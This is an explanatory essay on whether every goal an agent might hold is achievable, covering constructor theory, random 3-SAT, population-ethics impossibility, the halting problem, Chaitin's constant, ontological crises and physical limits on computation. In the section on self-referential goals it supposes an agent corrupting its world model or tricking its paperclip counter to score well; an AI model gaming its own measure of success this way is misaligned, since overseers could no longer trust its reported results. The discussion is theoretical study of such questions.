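He argues for this by contradiction. Suppose no law forbade some transformation, yet no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anyone knew. That impossibility would be a testable regularity in nature. All such regularities have explanations, and this one's explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. So a law would forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption.

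*Constructor Theory* makes the idea more precise. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or, approximately, a factory. A *task* specifies which starting states should become which final states. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) still use essentially this definition in *Tests of constructor theory*.

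A possible task in this sense must be reliably achievable, while a satisfiable goal might be reached only by luck. Deutsch notes that the random motion of molecules does assemble car parts into cars, at a very low rate, but that a car is overwhelmingly unlikely to appear without a factory. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) centers on this difference between a possible task and a process that the laws of motion permit. Those laws allow any process to run backwards, but a machine may be able to turn work entirely into heat even though no machine can reliably turn heat entirely into work.

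Part of the dichotomy is true by definition, because Deutsch defines a task as possible when the laws of nature set no limit on it. His argument about regularities then implies that any obstacle which no knowledge could overcome counts as a law or a consequence of one. For example, the laws of mechanics and electricity imply that pressing unconnected keys won't move a bolt, so they forbid opening a dummy lock this way without rewiring it. Any other physically impossible goal would also count as forbidden by the laws. The dichotomy is therefore compatible with a world where nearly every goal is reachable and with one where hardly any is.

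It does rule out a transformation that breaks no law of physics but that no possible knowledge could bring about. Deutsch told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics put insuperable obstacles in the way of creating knowledge. If he is right, a goal that an agent fails to reach only because it doesn't know enough is not impossible.

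Deutsch's dichotomy offers only limited help to a particular agent, however. In *Constructor Theory*, a task can be possible even if it never happens anywhere, and a lack of knowledge or wealth doesn't make it impossible. A cure may therefore be possible in this sense but come too late for a patient who has a year to live. Curing that patient within a year, starting from current medical knowledge, is a different task, and the dichotomy gives no reason to expect that it is possible.

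Deutsch also requires that a constructor be obtainable. If the laws of nature would let a machine go on existing, but nobody could ever build it from naturally occurring materials, he counts its task as impossible. His standard is therefore stricter than the one in the argument from the number of possible minds, which counts any mind that someone could specify, whether or not anything could produce it.

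Two further proposals in constructor theory would strengthen the case for satisfiability. Under the *composition principle*, a network of possible tasks is itself possible, provided the output of each task is a suitable input for the next. A long plan is therefore possible if its steps are possible and fit together in this way. The second proposal is the *universal constructor*, a programmable machine that could perform every possible task. Such a machine would give a restricted form of the stronger claim that one level of intelligence is enough for all goals, because one machine would be enough for all possible tasks.

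Deutsch gives an informal argument that a universal constructor could exist. Engineers could presumably program a robot to build anything people know how to build. If some task were possible but beyond humans, other beings could presumably create the knowledge it requires and build a robot for it. The two robots, together with a device that sends each job to the right one, could do everything either could do. Deutsch finds it implausible that a law of nature would forbid such cooperation, but he only conjectures that a universal constructor could exist. Marletto and colleagues still treat this as an assumption, and they place possible tests of it among the more speculative parts of their programme.

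An experiment can count against a principle of constructor theory by showing that a task the principle rules out is possible. No such experiment could refute the bare claim that every task is either possible or impossible, because that claim rules out no particular task. It becomes testable only when combined with principles that specify which tasks are possible.

Deutsch writes in *Constructor Theory* that the laws of physics forbid most transformations of one physical object into another that we might imagine.

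### How common impossible goals are depends on the count

Deutsch uses a chemical example that shows how easily the share of impossible goals can change. Three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen contain enough atoms for exactly two molecules of ammonia. Of the ten goals "make at least one molecule of ammonia", "make at least two", and so on up to ten, only the first two are possible, so 80% are impossible. If the list stopped at two, none would be impossible. With five times the starting material, all ten would be possible.

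The definition of a goal matters as much. Suppose there are ten outcomes, seven of which an agent can bring about and three of which no agent can. If every non-empty set of outcomes is a goal, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 goals. A goal is impossible only if all its outcomes are unreachable, which is true of 2³ − 1 = 7 goals. If a goal must instead be a single outcome, three of the ten goals are impossible.

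| What counts as a goal | Number of goals | Impossible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-empty set of outcomes | 1,023 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Any pair of outcomes | 45 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Any single outcome | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| "At least as good as this outcome" | 10 | 0.375 on average | 3.75% |

Counting all sets makes impossibility look rare because most sets are undemanding, with 638 of the 1,023 containing at least half of the outcomes. The effect is stronger with more outcomes. If an agent could reach only 10 outcomes out of 100, 0.1% of sets would be impossible, although 90% of single outcomes would be. Most goals people care about are closer to the demanding end. For example, a chess player wants to win, and wouldn't be equally happy with a random half of all possible outcomes.

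The last row of the table comes closest to satisfying a utility function in the sense of reaching a target. Suppose the function ranks the ten outcomes without ties and every ranking is equally likely. The target "at least as good as outcome X" is impossible only if X is unreachable and ranks above all seven reachable outcomes. Each of the three unreachable outcomes has a one in eight chance of ranking that high, so the expected number of impossible targets is 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 out of ten.

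Even so, an unreachable outcome comes first in 30% of the rankings. Each of these utility functions has at least one impossible target, so each is a counterexample to the universal claim. For the same ten outcomes, then, fewer than 4% of targets are impossible, but 30% of utility functions are not fully satisfiable.

When there are infinitely many goals, counting them can't establish what share are impossible. Adding "and also the opposite" to any description of a goal makes it impossible, so there are at least as many impossible descriptions as possible ones. Someone who claims that impossible goals are rare therefore needs a rule for how much weight each goal gets.

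Goals that combine many requirements show how abruptly the share can change. Suppose an agent controls 100 switches. Each requirement names three of them, with a position for each, and the agent meets it if at least one of the three is in the named position. Logicians call the whole list a *3-SAT formula*, the switches its variables and the requirements its clauses. A single requirement excludes one in eight of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings. If someone draws the requirements at random, with α of them per switch, the average number of settings that meet them all is

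(2 × (7/8)^α)¹⁰⁰.

With three requirements per switch, a formula has about five trillion solutions on average. With six, the average is 0.00002, so at most about two formulas in 100,000 have any solution.

The average number of solutions falls below one at about 5.2 requirements per switch. Most formulas become unsatisfiable before that point, but a few with huge numbers of solutions keep the average above one. Computer experiments and calculations from statistical physics put the change at about 4.27 requirements per switch. When there are many switches, almost all random formulas below this ratio are satisfiable and almost all of those above it are not. Greater intelligence can't help an agent satisfy an unsatisfiable formula, since no setting of the switches works. Random goals of the same form can thus be nearly all possible or nearly all impossible, depending on how many requirements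 they contain for each switch the agent controls.

### The goals that agents hold

A defender of the claim can reply that agents don't hold random goals. They may mostly hold goals that they or their designers have some reason to think reachable. If so, agents could rarely pursue impossible goals even if many of the goals one can describe are impossible.

An experiment with a language-model agent shows how such selection can work. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained the agent in Little-Zoo, a text-based environment that contains furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting scene, such as a room with certain objects. To grow a lion, the agent must first grow a herbivore, which requires a plant, which requires water. If the room has no water, the goal is impossible.

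Pairing every instruction with every scene gives about 20 million goals, most of them impossible. The researchers trained the agent on samples with similar proportions: 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. A sample of 25,000 goals contained only 25 that involved growing a carnivore. The 80% comes from how the researchers combined instructions with scenes, so it isn't an estimate of how often goals are impossible elsewhere.

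MAGELLAN is their method for choosing which goals the agent should practise. It estimates the agent's chance of success C at each goal g, now and at an earlier point in training, and calculates

learning progress = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

The agent usually picks goals in proportion to this number, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring. The chance of success at an impossible goal stays at zero, so the agent makes no progress on it and has no reason to choose it.

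The agent picks all its goals at random at the start of training, and the random share later falls to 20%. At first, about 80% of the goals it practises are therefore impossible. If its estimates of progress were exact, impossible goals would eventually come up only among the random picks and would make up 16% of the total (0.2 × 0.8). With this method, the agent learned to succeed at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method did this unless experts had sorted the goals in advance. One method that used the experts' groups learned even faster, because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could easily discard.

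But learning progress selects goals at which an agent is improving, which are not the same as reachable goals. An agent that always fails at a possible goal makes no more progress on it than on an impossible one. Gaven and colleagues found that, after training, the system had classified a few carnivore goals as impossible, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. Such a filter can discard goals that a more capable agent would reach, so its success at avoiding failure is weak evidence about which goals are impossible.

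Selection also depends on feedback. An agent that practises thousands of times can drop the goals that never work. It has no record of failures to learn from if it can attempt a goal only once, or if the result comes long after it has stopped acting. Ambition also works against selection. If there is a limit to what any agent can achieve, an agent that raises its target after each success will eventually adopt one beyond that limit.

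Many goals that people hold are satisfiable but still fail, and competition can make such failures common. If 100 runners each want to win a race and each has some chance, each of the 100 goals is satisfiable, but 99 of the runners will fail unless there is a tie.

People also hold impossible goals, sometimes for years. Deutsch describes an inventor trying to build a perpetual motion machine who believes that it doesn't work "because that axle exerts too small a torque on the wheel". The explanation is correct, but it makes a stronger axle look like the solution. The inventor has a reason to try again after every failure, but would stop on learning that the machine would violate a conservation law.

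## Which goals are impossible because of what they ask?

The dummy lock's keypad can't open it because a wire is missing, and a perpetual motion machine can't run because of the conservation of energy. Other goals are impossible because of their content. They may contradict themselves, require answers no program can compute, concern something that doesn't exist, or refer to the agent that holds them. A small change in wording often makes such a goal reachable, so it matters exactly what each one rules out.

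### Requirements that conflict

The simplest case, from Arbital's entry, is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Dividing a whole number by 2 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, never both, so no outcome would count as success, even with good luck or different laws of nature.

The goal of making the number of apples both even and odd probably doesn't refute the claim that every utility function is satisfiable. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and in no outcome is the number of apples both even and odd. A function meant to assign 1 to that case and 0 to everything else therefore assigns 0 to every outcome, so every agent reaches the function's maximum. A target of 1 is then no more meaningful than a target of 2 at the lock. The dummy lock is the better counterexample because a keypad opening a lock involves no contradiction.

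Circular preferences drop out for a similar reason. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Arbital's entry, asks whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have them. Such an agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Its utility function would need

U(tea) > U(coffee) > U(juice) > U(tea),

and no numbers satisfy that. The agent has no utility function, so it can't be a counterexample to a claim about all of them.

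Contradictions are harder to notice when they are spread over several requirements, each of which looks reasonable. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discusses examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose someone wants to rank all possible populations from worse to better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proposed four conditions for such a ranking, which all apply when other things are equal:

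- *Quality.* There is a population in which everyone has the same very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off and adding people whose welfare is positive doesn't make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
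- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations have the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

No ranking meets all four conditions. To see why, let A be the population that Quality requires, say a million people, each with a welfare of 100, and let "very low" welfare mean anything up to 3.

1. Raise the million to 101 and add a group of people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is at least as good as A.
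2. If the added group is large enough, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good again, by inequality aversion.
3. Putting everyone at 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance.
4. But by Quality, A is at least as good as a population with everyone at 3.

The last population would therefore have to be better than itself, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions, however clever its designer. A ranking can satisfy three of them. Ranking populations by total welfare violates only Quality, and ranking them by average welfare violates only dominance addition.

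One response is to give up a condition, as some philosophers do when they accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into AI systems that make decisions about people's lives, because people agree so little about which condition to give up. He prefers to leave some comparisons open, and he proves that at least two must be left open. In the example, suppose only the comparison between A and everyone at 3 is open. The first three steps still imply that everyone at 3 is better than A, so the comparison isn't open after all.

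A ranking with gaps contradicts none of the conditions outright but doesn't fully meet them, so it achieves a weaker goal than the original. It also gives no guidance when an agent has to choose between two populations it doesn't compare. The agent could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley considers none of his suggestions ideal.

### Answers that no program can give

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. There is nothing contradictory about a complete list of correct answers, since every program either halts on a given input or doesn't. Yet no program can produce all of them. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof:

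1. Suppose that some program H always answers correctly whether a program p would halt on a given input.
2. Use H to write another program, q. When q receives a program p, it asks H whether p would halt if given its own text as input. If H answers yes, q goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, q halts.
3. Now run q on its own text. If H answers that q halts on this input, q loops forever. If H answers that it doesn't, q halts.
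4. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that this proof isn't in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which writers often credit for it, and that Turing designed his machines never to halt. He did prove that no program can decide whether another program will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in print in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

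The proof doesn't identify any single question that every program gets wrong. For one program and one input, the correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", gives it. The program q shows only that the particular H it was built from fails, and another program may be right about q. This is like the endless row of doors, where there is an agent for each door but none for all of them. Here a theorem rules out a program that answers every question correctly, so more skill wouldn't help.

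Whether this refutes the universal claim depends on what counts as an agent. Consider a utility function that gives 1 for answering every halting question correctly, one after another forever, and 0 otherwise. If an agent can be any function from histories to actions, some agent satisfies this utility function, because one such function gives all the correct answers. If an agent must follow a program without randomness, no agent can satisfy it. A program that tosses a coin for each answer has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ of getting the first n right and a probability of zero of getting them all right, although the correct sequence is as possible as any other endless sequence of tosses. The theorem therefore rules out a method for answering every halting question, but it doesn't rule out answering any finite number of them correctly.

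### A thousand digits of Chaitin's constant

Chaitin's constant, written Ω, packs the answers to all halting questions into one number. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, with a coin toss supplying each bit. Ω is the probability that the computer eventually halts:

Ω = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt.

If a machine halted only on the programs 0 and 110, this would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. A *universal* machine, which can run any program, halts on infinitely many of them. Ω is a family of numbers, one for each universal machine (Barmpalias, 2017, *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*).

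The first n bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose we know from the first three bits that Ω is at least 0.625 and less than 0.75. We can run all programs in parallel and add each program's share to a running total when it halts. Once the total reaches 0.625, any program of up to three bits that is still running will run forever, because halting would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω. A program that could print any number of bits of Ω would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

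An agent could compute 1,000 digits of Ω, because some program prints them, as with any answer short enough to write down. An agent that guesses has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of being right. But no agent can keep deriving digits of Ω indefinitely from a short set of principles. For each universal machine there is a constant c such that no program shorter than n − c bits prints the first n bits of Ω and stops. A program that prints a long enough stretch must therefore contain nearly all the information it prints.

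In a sense, a simple program can even find the 1,000 digits. It adds up the shares of the programs that have halted so far and displays the first 1,000 digits of the total. The total rises towards Ω, so after some finite time the display is correct and never changes again. But no program can work out, for every number of digits, how long that takes. Someone watching the display would eventually see the right digits but couldn't tell that they were final.

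In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined the first 64 bits of Ω for one machine, or about 19 decimal digits. They tested all its programs of up to 84 bits, in a standard compressed form, by running each for up to 100 instructions and proving that those still running would never halt. About 3.2 million programs halted. These results don't settle all 84 bits of Ω, because longer programs could together contribute enough to change some of them. They proved that the longer programs contribute less than 2⁻⁶⁸ in total, which makes the first 64 bits certain.

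The method can't keep producing more bits indefinitely, because no general procedure can prove that long-running programs never halt. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) describes the result as "a formidable finite glimpse, not a scalable computation".

ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and mathematicians can carry out almost all of ordinary mathematics in it. Gregory Chaitin, after whom the constant is named, showed that ZFC can determine only finitely many bits of any Ω, assuming that what it proves about arithmetic is true. For some machines, it can't determine even the first bit. Calude and colleagues explain that this doesn't conflict with the 64 known bits, because infinitely many machines share the same Ω and what ZFC can prove about Ω depends on which machine is used to define it. For any Ω and any finite number of bits, there is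 a machine defining that Ω for which ZFC can determine that many bits.

| Goal | Can a program reach it? |
|---|---|
| Print the first 1,000 digits of Ω | Yes, if it contains them |
| Eventually display the first 1,000 digits and keep displaying them | Yes, by adding up the programs that halt |
| Print the first n digits for any n that a user chooses | No |
| Prove the first 1,000 digits from ZFC | For some machines |
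| Prove every digit from one sound set of axioms that a program can list | No |

Adding the digits to ZFC as a new axiom would give a very short proof of them. But an agent would need some other reason to believe the axiom, and for most digits it has none.

### Goals about things that do not exist

Early chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, and burning materials combine with oxygen instead. Geraschenko asks whether an agent could maximize phlogiston the way another might maximize paperclips, and if not, how the two goals differ. Even a paperclip maximizer might revise its idea of a paperclip on learning that static electricity can hold papers together.

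Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases had different answers, and referred to a thought experiment about diamonds. *Ontology identification* gives a version in which an agent wants as much diamond as possible but can only imagine worlds made of classical atoms, as physicists described them around 1900. The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so the carbon atoms in the agent's models don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't.

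The two cases differ in degree. A nucleus surrounded by electrons does almost everything that a classical carbon atom was supposed to do, so the diamond maximizer has an obvious substitute. Nothing comes as close to phlogiston. Chemists thought that wood was rich in phlogiston and that burning released it into the air, so a phlogiston maximizer could either stockpile unburnt fuel or set fire to everything. The original goal doesn't settle which of these opposite plans is right.

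*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies how an agent might make such a translation. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new model in which its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it can no longer calculate how good a state is.

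An agent could avoid such a crisis by caring only about its own perceptions, which don't change with its theories. De Blanc again prefers utility that depends on the world, so he suggests translating the utility function instead. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability φ(t | s) that it corresponds to each state t of the old one. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

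U_new(s) = sum over t of φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

A computer searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model best predict the other's behavior. The predictions cover the effects of the agent's actions and what the agent will observe.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The new utility function gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

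The corridor is an easy case because the new model only divides the same space more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that changes of ontology are many different problems of varying difficulty, and treats changes of this sort as one broad group. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it would take too much computation for large models.

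The method can also lead to the conclusion that a goal is impossible. Suppose the agent had wanted to reach a treasure room beyond the corridor, but nothing in its new model corresponds even partly to that room. The translated utility function then assigns 0 to every state, so no policy can achieve a utility above 0.

Colthurst (2013) objects that de Blanc's translated utility function fits the new model formally but probably isn't the one the agent really wants. He also thinks that the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how to translate the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to below the speed of light and also specified how to combine them.

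The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that any goal for the whole future will reliably stay well defined. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that tries to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then gains a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that souls don't exist. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way.

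He doesn't have this worry about tasks with a limited setting, such as winning a game of chess. But he argues that a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and that it isn't clear physics has a well-defined end of time. This standard is too strict, because a goal only has to separate success from failure, which doesn't require choosing one arrangement of particles. For example, "Never let this lamp go out" covers all of time but leaves nearly everything else open.

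Tegmark thinks the only goals sure to remain well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent are those stated purely in physical terms, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy. De Blanc's example casts doubt on even these goals. Reaching a temperature defined by the movement of atoms is a physical goal, but it becomes unclear when the theory of physics changes.

### Impossible, or in need of reinterpretation?

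When the thing an agent valued turns out not to exist, we can call its goal impossible or work out what the goal should now mean. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) takes the first view of extreme cases, arguing that some utility functions don't correspond even remotely to the physics of our universe and that minds with such functions will certainly not accomplish their aims.

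The case for reinterpretation is strongest when the new theory explains the old concept. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, someone who values warmth learns that it consists of the disordered motion of particles. Warm water is still warm, so they needn't conclude that warmth doesn't exist, and they can attach their old feelings to the new description. A commenter in *which values are stable under ontology* similarly argues that nobody stopped valuing people after concluding that they are collections of atoms and not immortal souls.

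But reinterpreting a goal can change what an agent values. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines an egoist who comes to believe, with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist used to care only about their own future self. If no single future person is fully them, a reasonable translation of their old values gives some weight to everyone who is partly them, including people they previously ignored. The egoist may be able to satisfy this new utility function without satisfying the old one.

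How the universal claim applies therefore depends on the original function. If it rewarded warmth, whatever warmth turned out to be, it already covered the motion of particles and needs no reinterpretation. If it rewarded phlogiston as the chemists described it, no real outcome contains any, so no agent can reach a target above zero. Unlike the apples case, a world with phlogiston involves no contradiction. If the function assigns numbers only to the states of a mistaken model, real outcomes have no defined utility until someone extends the function.

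An agent that reinterprets its goal after failing could make any failure look like success, just as an observer can fit a utility function to behaviour afterwards. The agent should therefore choose a new meaning based on how well it preserves the old concept's role, as in de Blanc's method, and not on how easy the new goal is to reach.

### Goals that refer to the agent

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong sets aside some goals about an agent's own intelligence, including wanting to be much less efficient. This goal is possible, since an agent with access to its own hardware could achieve it by smashing that hardware with a hammer. But the goal is hard to combine with intelligence, as with Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent.

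His other main example can be truly impossible. The agent wants to prove the *Gödel statement* of a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed how to take any set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program can list, and construct a statement G that amounts to "these axioms do not prove G". If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that they prove it, and so contradict themselves. So if they are consistent, they don't prove G, which makes G true.

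Suppose an agent can prove whatever follows from a set of axioms T₁. A more intelligent version of it would use T₂, a still more intelligent one T₃, and so on. Each set is consistent and proves everything the one before it does. The agent's goal is to prove the Gödel statement of the axioms its next version would use. At first this is G₂, the Gödel statement of T₂. T₂ doesn't prove G₂, so T₁ doesn't either. If the agent upgrades itself to T₂, its next version would use T₃, so its goal becomes proving G₃. The agent fails at every level, because each upgrade changes the statement it has to prove to one that its new axioms can't prove either.

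The problem goes away if the target stays fixed at G₂ as the agent becomes more intelligent. To prove G₂, the agent needs only the axioms of T₂ plus an axiom stating that T₂ is consistent. A later version of the agent, or a different agent, might well have these axioms.

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, an online post by the pseudonymous writer lsusr, argues that Armstrong's exception is much broader than it sounds, because it covers any goal that refers to any part of the agent's intelligence machinery. An agent that wants to improve the physical world is itself part of that world, so its model of the world must include the agent. The agent could then score well by corrupting the model to show a perfect world. To prevent this, lsusr argues, the agent's values must include keeping the model intact, so not every set of values is compatible with great intelligence.

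Several commenters disagree. One replies that an agent doesn't need to value an accurate model for its own sake, because it needs one to achieve anything difficult. Another considers an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible "as counted by my paperclip-counting-machinery". If it tricks the counter, it has satisfied its utility function as stated, and only someone who wanted real paperclips has reason to complain.

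A third commenter, Nesov, objects that an agent with a self-referring goal could still build a separate optimizer of unlimited intelligence. The optimizer's goal would refer to the original agent as "that agent over there" instead of "myself". People may be in a similar position, since they want to remain the kind of beings they value and can leave the optimizing to something else. lsusr replies that the references are still circular, because the agent's goal refers to the optimizer and the optimizer's goal refers to the agent. Nesov answers that this doesn't limit how intelligent the optimizer can be. Nesov's argument is stronger on whether goals can be reached, because lsusr's argument restricts what a powerful agent can value but doesn't show that any particular outcome is unreachable.

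Delegation works only if the goal doesn't specify who must achieve it or how. An external optimizer could make the agent less efficient or prove G₂ for it. But it can't help an agent that wants to prove G₂ *itself*, just as a drill can't help one that wants to open the lock with its keypad. Arbital makes a similar exception for goals that require a certain way of thinking, not just a result. Its example is making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips, where a factory could make the paperclips but couldn't give the agent that reason.

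## Which goals does the physical world put out of reach?

A goal can be free of contradictions, concern only things that exist and not mention the agent, yet still be physically impossible. Suppose someone on Earth wants to send a question to Mars and receive the reply within a minute. Mars never comes much closer than 55 million kilometres. Light takes about three minutes to cover that distance, and no signal travels faster, so the round trip takes at least six minutes.

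Whether a goal is satisfiable still depends on how it is worded. Someone who knows the person on Mars well could predict the reply within seconds, and a stranger could guess it. Having the right answer within a minute is therefore satisfiable, although receiving it from Mars is not.

### Heat, work and information

One kind of perpetual motion machine would give out more energy than it takes in, which would violate the conservation of energy. The other kind would draw heat from its surroundings, such as the sea, and turn all of it into work. That would conserve energy but violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Entropy measures how much information about the system's exact state is missing.

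The second kind matters more here, because intelligence once seemed to offer a way around the law. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches the molecules of a gas and uses what it sees to sort them, which lowers the gas's entropy. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer can in principle carry out reversible operations without giving off heat, but erasing a bit of memory raises entropy by a fixed minimum, as Rolf Landauer showed. At room temperature, this means at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per bit. A demon with a finite memory has to keep erasing its records to make room for new ones.

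The demon's gain is also limited. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, show that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without measuring it. The demon therefore gains at most one bit of order for every bit it records, and loses at least as much when it erases the record. A more intelligent demon could waste less, but it could never make a net gain.

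Unlike the conservation of energy, the second law can be violated by chance. If a box contains 100 gas molecules that move independently, there is about one chance in 10³⁰ of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment. The goal of turning a little heat entirely into work once is therefore satisfiable, but the chance of a machine doing so day after day shrinks towards zero.

### How much a computer can compute

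Physics also limits how fast a computer can work. A system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. From this, Lloyd derives

operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Converting a mass of one kilogram entirely into energy gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that uses all this energy for computing, could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor slows down in proportion.

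Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to all the matter in the observable universe. It can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. For comparison, by Lloyd's generous estimate, all the world's computers performed 10³¹ operations in the two years up to 2001. The ultimate laptop could perform that many in about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

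These are upper bounds, and Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever get near them. Present computers are still very far below them. He points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, reflects human ingenuity rather than a law of nature, so its end wouldn't show that computers had reached a physical limit.

### Making the universe's hash zero

Yudkowsky's goal of making the SHA-512 value of the universe's quantum state zero as often as possible shows what these bounds can and can't prove. An easier goal is to find any computer file whose SHA-512 value is zero. If the values behave like random numbers, an agent that tries one file after another needs about 10¹⁵⁴ tries on average. Even if each try took only one operation, the ultimate laptop would need more than 10¹⁰³ seconds. A computer made of all the matter in the universe and running since the Big Bang would have had about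 one chance in 10³⁴ of finding such a file.

But this applies only to trying files one by one. A quantum search needs roughly the square root of the number of tries, about 10⁷⁷, well within the bound for the universe. A mathematical weakness in SHA-512 might reduce the number much further. To show that a limit on computing makes a goal impossible, we must therefore also prove that every method needs more steps than the limit allows, and for most problems nobody has such a proof.

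However fast it can search, an agent pursuing the original goal must know the state whose hash it wants to control, and the agent is part of that state. According to Lloyd, an accurate simulation of the universe takes at least as many bits and operations as the universe can provide. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their environment, argues more generally that such an agent can't store an accurate and detailed model of its environment because it is smaller than the environment. Every step of the agent's calculation also changes the universe's state, and changing even one bit of the state's description gives an unrelated hash.

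Even if each of the 10¹²⁰ operations had produced a new state of the universe, the chance that at least one had a hash of zero would be about one in 10³⁴. No known policy gives a better chance. Arbital calls the goal "exceptionally intractable", which is more accurate than "impossible".

### Controls that do not reach

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has examples where luck can't help either. Suppose two quantities, x and y, both start at 0. An agent can act as often as it likes, and each time it chooses any number u, positive or negative, which is added to both quantities. It can reach (3, 3) in one action by choosing u = 3, but it can never reach (3, 5), because y − x would have to be 2 and every action leaves that difference at 0.

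This argument depends on spotting a quantity that stays fixed. The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test that doesn't. Write the state as a column of numbers s, and suppose that each action changes it to

As + Bu,

where the matrix A describes what the system does by itself and B describes the effect of the action. Starting from zero, the state is Bu₁ after one action and ABu₁ + Bu₂ after two. The agent can therefore reach exactly those states that are combinations of B, AB, A²B and so on. With n quantities, the first n of these columns are enough, because later ones never add a new direction. The test is whether these n columns contain n independent directions, which mathematicians call having *rank* n.

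In the example, x and y keep their values between actions, so A changes nothing and AB is the same as B:

B = (1, 1), AB = (1, 1).

The two columns point in the same direction, so the rank is 1 when it needs to be 2. The agent can move anywhere along the line x = y but cannot leave it. This holds for every controller, however intelligent, because the calculation does not depend on how the agent chooses u.

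The agent doesn't necessarily need a second control. Suppose y also doubles by itself at each step, before the agent's action takes effect. Then AB = (1, 2), which points in a different direction from B, and the rank is 2. To reach (3, 5), the agent adds 2, which gives (2, 2). At the next step, y doubles to 4, and adding 1 gives (3, 5). One control is enough here because the two quantities respond differently to the same series of actions.

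Balancing two sticks upright on one palm works the same way. If the sticks are equally long, every movement of the hand affects both tilts equally, so no movement can correct a difference between them. If their lengths differ, the right movements can in principle bring both upright, at least from small tilts.

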